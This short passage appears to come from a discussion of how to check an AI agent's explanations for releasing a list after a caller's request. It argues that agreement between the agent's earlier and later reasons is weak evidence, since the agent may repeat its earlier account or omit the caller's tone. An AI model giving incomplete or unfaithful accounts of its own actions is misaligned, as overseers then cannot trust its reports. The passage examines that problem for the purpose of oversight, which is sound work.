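Agreement between the agent's earlier and later reasons is also weak evidence, since both accounts may leave out the caller's tone. If the agent can see its earlier reasons when it writes the later ones, it may repeat them. Asking in a fresh session avoids this, but the model then has only the log and must guess why the agent released the list, much as any other reader would.
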